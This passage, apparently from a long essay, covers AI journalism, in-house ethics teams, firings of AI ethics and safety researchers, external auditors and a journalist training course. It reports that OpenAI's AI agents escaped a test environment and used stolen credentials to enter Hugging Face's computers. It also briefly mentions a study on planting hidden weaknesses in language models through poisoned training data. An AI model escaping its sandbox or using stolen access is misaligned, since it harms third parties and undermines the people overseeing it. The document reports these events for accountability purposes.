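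Companies also judged their staff by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, which put the burden of proof on the critics. An intern, called James in the study, worked for a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His team had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by restraining it, and he never saw any that was good enough. The company also reorganised its teams so often that he had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff who relied on personal influence lost their contacts with each reorganisation.

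A director at another large company told the interviewer he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because fairness problems rarely came up. Academics had repeatedly criticised that company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew to ask about ethics teams. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of such a team at their company.

These findings are better evidence of how the obstacles work than of how common they are. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who declined probably included some of the people with the worst experiences, but perhaps also contented employees with no reason to take the risk. The researchers also did not check what happened to the products.

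The interviews and Gebru's case together, though, explain why in-house critics are weak. Other people decide whether they can publish, how much they can spend, whether a product launches and whether they keep their jobs. One interviewee started a company's ethics programme but left because he expected to have to stop a bad product just before its launch, with no protection if he did. Several interviewees mentioned Gebru as a warning, particularly for people from minorities, who were often the most committed to the work.

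### What insiders can do

An ethics team still has access that outsiders lack. The researchers who built AdFisher could show that Google's job ads differed for men and women but not why, and Obermeyer's team found the flaw in the health algorithm only after hospitals had been using it. Someone inside either company could have examined the design and perhaps changed it before it harmed anyone. Outside academics are also not always independent, since many take money from the companies.

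The people Ali and colleagues interviewed had their best results when a team consulted them while still designing a product, because they could then change its direction or persuade the team not to use AI at all. A few worked for companies that required an assessment at the start of every project and sent sensitive projects to a committee for approval. Such a rule helps a good deal because it does not depend on anyone's charm or contacts. Most interviewees had nothing like it and envied the established checks for privacy and security.

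Persuasion has its own drawback. One of the women in the study said she rarely used words like "fairness" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This is sensible when a flaw also makes the product worse, as when a speech system fails to understand some accents, but it helps little when the harm falls on people who are not customers or when the harmful version makes more money. In-house ethics teams are therefore likely to be more useful for repairing products than for questioning whether the company should sell them.

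### OpenAI's safety researchers

Specialists in the AI-safety camp also often work for the companies, on in-house teams that study whether AI systems could cause severe harm or escape control. In 2026, OpenAI's team had a real case to investigate. The company disclosed in July that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to enter the computers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which published a detailed report in late August.

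On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, but gave no details. It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

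Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation, Balesni had also been involved in it, and Wang had helped lead the programme that sets out the arguments for a system's safety. They denied being the source of a press leak. Their main complaint was that OpenAI had punished conduct it had treated as normal a month earlier, so their former colleagues could no longer tell what the rules allowed. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement.

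As in 2020, a company employed people to look for dangers in its products, ended their employment abruptly and said the reason was their conduct, not their findings. Both disputes concerned procedures that the researchers considered unclear or newly strict. Both also gave the remaining employees reason to become more cautious, whether or not the company intended that.

The OpenAI case is harder for outsiders to judge because the messages to METR and the policies OpenAI invoked are not public, whereas anyone can read the "Stochastic Parrots" paper and both emails and decide whether Google overreacted. Details of a break-in can also be dangerous if misused, which gives an employer a better reason for secrecy than a review of published research does. OpenAI's decision was defensible if the researchers carelessly passed on such details, but if they shared only what the investigation required,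 the company punished them for helping the outside scrutiny it had invited.

OpenAI also had no paper to suppress, since METR had published its report more than a month before the dismissals became public. Nobody disputes that the company fired the three, none of whom had offered to leave.

### Auditors from outside

An obvious remedy is to hire people whose careers do not depend on one company. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, adds that the companies are to announce by the same day a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents had entered Hugging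 Face's. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

These promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An auditor with other clients depends less on any one of them than Gebru or Korbak did on their employer. But the company still chooses the auditor, and none of the dated commitments gives the auditor a right to publish its findings or delay a product. Without such a right, good access may not achieve much. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80 percent had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

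## Editing and teaching AI coverage, and the ethics and safety camps, 2022 to 2026

From July 2022 Simonite influenced AI coverage mainly through other people's articles. He led WIRED's reporters covering Silicon Valley, and launched and edited its AI newsletter, Fast Forward. The Washington Post's announcement of his hiring, published by Talking Biz News, highlighted several stories from those years. One reported that San Francisco's robotaxis sometimes trap human drivers. Another described gruelling conditions for contractors as the scooter-rental business collapsed. A third revealed that OpenAI had signed a letter of intent to buy chips from a company backed by its chief executive, Sam Altman.

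These stories are weaker evidence of Simonite's views than articles he wrote, because the reporters found the facts and interpreted them. The Post's editors wrote that he commissioned the scooter story, but that he "helped reporters break news" on the OpenAI one, which could mean anything from suggesting the idea to tightening the draft. The editors also had good reason to praise a new colleague.

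### Altman's stake in a chip supplier

The chip company was Rain AI, a start-up working on processors that imitate the brain. According to DCD, a data-centre trade publication, WIRED found that OpenAI signed the letter in 2019, when Altman was already running the company, and planned to spend $51 million on the chips once they were available. Altman had personally invested more than $1 million in Rain.

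As OpenAI's chief executive, Altman had a duty to get it the best chips at the best price. As an investor in Rain, he stood to gain if OpenAI paid too much or passed over a better supplier. This is a conflict of interest even if he never acted on it. The usual safeguard is to tell the board and let somebody else decide, so how serious the conflict was depends on what OpenAI's directors knew and who approved the letter. WIRED published the story shortly after the board had fired Altman over his communications with it and then reinstated him. Outsiders were already asking what he had told his directors.

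The Decoder's *OpenAI to buy neuromorphic AI chips for $51 million* made clear that the letter did not commit OpenAI to buy anything. The Information later reported that the purchase depended on a successful pilot and never happened. Rain failed to find a buyer for the company and nearly closed, and OpenAI took only some of its patents. OpenAI therefore seems to have lost little, but a letter like this can help a start-up long before anyone pays, because its founders can tell investors that a famous customer is waiting.

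Besides Rain, Altman had invested in the chipmaker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, both of which The Information reported had benefited from doing business with OpenAI. Counting companies to measure the concentration of AI research, as Calo did in 2017, misses such ties. Two firms can look independent even when someone who influences what one buys owns part of the other, which sells to it.

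### The Post and its owner

Simonite joined the Post as tech companies editor in June 2024 (Roush, 2024, *Washington Post hires Simonite as tech companies editor*). The paper has a conflict of interest because its owner, Jeff Bezos, founded Amazon, which rents out computing power for AI and has invested in Anthropic. Geoffrey Fowler, a former Post technology columnist, wrote that nobody at the paper ever told him to leave Amazon alone or that Bezos was displeased (quoted in Roush, 2026, *The truth about covering Amazon for Washington Post*). Fowler had left the paper by then, so he had less reason to protect it. His account is good evidence against direct interference in his own column, but it cannot rule out that others avoided proposing stories about Amazon.

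Staffing may be the bigger problem, because an investigation like the one into Rain takes reporters who have time to find documents and insiders. In February 2026 the Post laid off Nitasha Tiku, who had covered the wealth and power of technology executives since 2019 (Roush, 2026, *Tiku among the Washington Post layoffs*). Its technology policy editor, James Graff, was also leaving (Roush, 2026, *Tech policy editor Graff departs Washington Post*).

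### The AI Spotlight Series

Simonite also helped design the AI Spotlight Series, a course for other journalists from the Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that supports reporting. The series started in April 2024 with about 40 journalists in Berkeley. Karen Hao, who had covered AI for MIT Technology Review and The Wall Street Journal, proposed it and led its design. The other co-designers were the investigative reporters Lam Thuy Vo and Gabriel Geiger, and Gideon Lichfield, a former editor-in-chief of WIRED.

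The course has three tracks. The first is a 90-minute introduction for reporters on any subject. The second takes six hours over three days and teaches experienced technology reporters to investigate bias, request public records and cultivate sources inside companies. The third teaches editors to judge pitches, headlines and artwork. The Pulitzer Center's *AI Spotlight Series* describes the course's aim as holding companies and governments accountable "while avoiding both hype and unnecessary alarmism".

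The editors' track exists because trained reporters still need editors who will publish their work. Marina Walker Guevara, the center's executive editor, said in Nieman Lab's *Pulitzer's AI Spotlight Series will train 1,000 journalists on AI accountability reporting* (2024) that editors usually answered these reporters' pitches by saying they did not cover technology, or by offering an introduction to a friend at WIRED. She wanted editors to see that an algorithm used by their own city was a local story.

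The organisers had hoped to train 1,000 journalists. By January 2025 they had trained more than 1,600 from 122 countries, according to Pulitzer Center's *Reflections on the Inaugural AI Spotlight Series* (2025). By that November they had trained nearly 3,000. How much the journalists learned is less clear. The center reported that 96 percent of 278 respondents found the introduction beneficial and that 92 percent of respondents from the editors' course would recommend it, but it had received feedback from 290 people in all. If that total covers every survey, the other two courses drew at most 12 responses between them, and the 92 percent could represent 11 of 12 people.

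Indulekha Aravind, a features writer in India with no background in technology, investigated how much water data centres use in cities with water shortages. She said she would not have taken up the subject without the session.

One of the course's funders is the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab. IBM was among the seven companies on Calo's list, so a course on holding such companies to account receives money connected with one of them. This does not show that IBM had any say in the teaching.

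### Looking for stories at each stage

The course's framework follows an AI system's development through four stages, which Geiger and Vo explain in a guide for the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). At each stage, a reporter asks what the problem is, who is behind it and who bears the consequences.

The first stage is data. Companies may have used personal information or copyrighted books without permission, and they often rely on low-paid workers to label images or sort through violent text. The second is computing power, which includes the chips and data centres that train a model and the electricity, water and minerals they consume. The third is the model itself, which reporters check for bias and errors. The fourth is the application, where an adequate model can still do damage if an official trusts it too much or uses it for the wrong job.

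An investigation of Grab, the dominant ride-hailing app in the Philippines, illustrates work on the third stage. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism could not see Grab's pricing formula, and the government had no data to give it, so twenty researchers tried to book rides on ten routes across Manila every hour from 6 a.m. to midnight for a week. They also took data from the app's software interface, for a total of more than 8,000 entries, as Ilagan, Geiger and colleagues (2025) explain in the conference slides *Cracking the Black Box*. Every fare included a surge fee, which Grab should have charged only when traffic was heavy.

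Like the AdFisher study of Google's job ads, this test could establish a pattern but not its cause. Grab replied that high demand sometimes persists and that higher fares attract drivers. That may be true of some hours on some routes, but a surge charge that never stops is effectively part of the regular price. The remaining questions were what the rules required, who had set them and who should have enforced them. The transport regulator held hearings, and Grab took part.

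Geiger and his colleagues recommend this kind of outside testing mostly for companies. Government systems are often simpler, and a reporter can sometimes obtain the design through a public records request. With a company, the alternative to outside testing is usually an employee willing to talk, so the treatment of in-house critics affects journalists' work too.

Little of the framework can be credited to Simonite. Joanna Kao, the Pulitzer Center's AI editor, called it "Hao's framework" when the center released the curriculum (Pulitzer Center, 2025). The online lessons come from Hao, Vo, Geiger and Lichfield. Simonite's clearest documented role is as a coach, with Hao and Lichfield, at an editors' workshop advertised for July 2024 (Pulitzer Center, *AI Spotlight Series*, 2024). He probably contributed most to the editors' track, but no lesson bears his name.

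### Simonite and the two camps

The course leans towards the AI-ethics camp. Hao told Nieman Lab that the best way to make AI benefit everybody was to cover the most vulnerable communities, which have had the least say in it. The framework's chart lists exploited labour, bias, surveillance and emissions, but not loss of control. Simonite presumably accepted this approach in general, since he put his name to the course, but its emphases may not all be his.

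His choice of subjects also leans that way. As a reporter he covered the biased health algorithm and Gebru's dismissal, and as an editor he commissioned the story on scooter contractors. Gebru puts present harms first. KQED's *The Fight for “Ethical AI” and the Hidden Laborers Behind Artificial Intelligence* quotes an essay she co-wrote, which describes AI systems as "fueled by millions of underpaid workers". But Simonite also interviewed Bostrom, and the Rain story belongs to neither camp. Calo, not Simonite, argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Simonite's own line from 2017, that great power brings great responsibility, does not rank one danger above another.

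The AI-ethics camp holds the people who fund and direct AI work responsible, not only individual engineers. Gebru argued in Marketplace's *Timnit Gebru envisions a future for smart, ethical AI* (2021) that ethical AI requires rethinking the incentives behind it. The AI-safety camp also blames the companies, but often treats competition as the main difficulty, since a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Simonite's signed articles on Google explained the company's incentives but did not argue that anyone should change them.

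The camps differ most over evidence. When the AI researcher Oren Etzioni surveyed his colleagues to show that experts did not fear superintelligence, MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that he had missed the point, because *Superintelligence* was influential for its reasoning, not its surveys. The reply was fair, since a poll cannot refute an argument. But newspaper readers cannot check an argument about machines that do not exist as easily as they can check a count of surge fees on 8,000 fares.

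Reporters who cannot judge the argument tend to rely on the people making it. CJR's *Q&A* (2025) cites the columnist Ezra Klein, who wrote that "person after person" from the laboratories and government had told him that AI would soon match humans at any mental task. Such people know more than outsiders, but many also profit from the belief. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, a reply to the technology journalist Casey Newton, accuses the whole profession of favouring the industry's claims. That criticism could apply to Simonite's two 2017 articles on Google, but not to his story on Facebook's M, which reported the company's refusals.

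He proposes no remedy in the articles discussed here, which is normal for a news reporter. On AI Health Podcast's *A 5-Minute Explanation*, he discussed the difficulty of keeping the public informed about AI and health, a concern either camp could share. His work resembles the AI-ethics camp's in its subjects and its preference for covering documented harm, but accountability reporting on any subject shares that preference.

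### The calls for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, a group of 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI if that became necessary, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Altman and Musk agreed with him, while President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. Cheng's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (2026) called it a rare moment of agreement but noted that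 other forces were still pushing for speed. By 16 September the wider industry was divided over slowing down, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

Both camps can support much of this, and also the outside auditors that six companies have promised the White House they will hire. Coxon complained that a few companies were taking risks on everybody's behalf, and the AI-ethics camp had long objected to how much those companies decide for everyone else. Both camps have reason to want testers a company cannot dismiss, after what happened to Gebru at Google and to the three safety researchers at OpenAI.

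The two camps would still test for different things. A safety evaluator might check whether a model can break out of its test environment, but that would not show whether a hospital's software underestimates how sick Black patients are. Slowing down the leading laboratories would not raise a data labeller's pay, and it would not have helped those patients, because the program came from elsewhere.

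The camps also have different reasons to worry about who controls the slowdown. If the leading companies agree on it among themselves, they may preserve their lead and save money on a race that has become very expensive. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), a commentary from The Conversation republished by EconoTimes, raised the possibility of a "strategic retreat". Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely would still much prefer a self-interested slowdown to none, but it could make the problem worse for someone mainly concerned with corporate power.

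### Harms that have not happened yet

Accountability reporting usually starts from a person who has suffered or a decision that went wrong, then works back to whoever was responsible. This method is poorly suited to existential risk, which has no victims to interview until it is too late for the story to help. A newsroom that insisted on documented harm could cover biased algorithms thoroughly and still miss the largest danger. The course warns against "unnecessary alarmism", but people disagree about how much alarm is necessary.

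Reporters can still investigate decisions before anyone gets hurt. OpenAI never bought the chips in the Rain story, but the conflict of interest was worth exposing. Similarly, a reporter can find out whether a company ran the safety tests it promised, what they showed and who overruled the staff who objected. Near misses also leave evidence, as when OpenAI's agents escaped into Hugging Face's computers. In their slides, Ilagan and her colleagues recommend covering the deliberate poisoning of training data, a threat they consider underexplored. They cite a study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden weakness in language models of various sizes.

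This answers only part of the objection. Reporters can catch a company breaking its safety rules, but a company might also cause a catastrophe while following rules that are too weak. To judge the rules, reporters have to explain the technical argument and find independent specialists who can challenge it. Simonite's 2017 article on AutoML explained the technical argument but didn't include such specialists.
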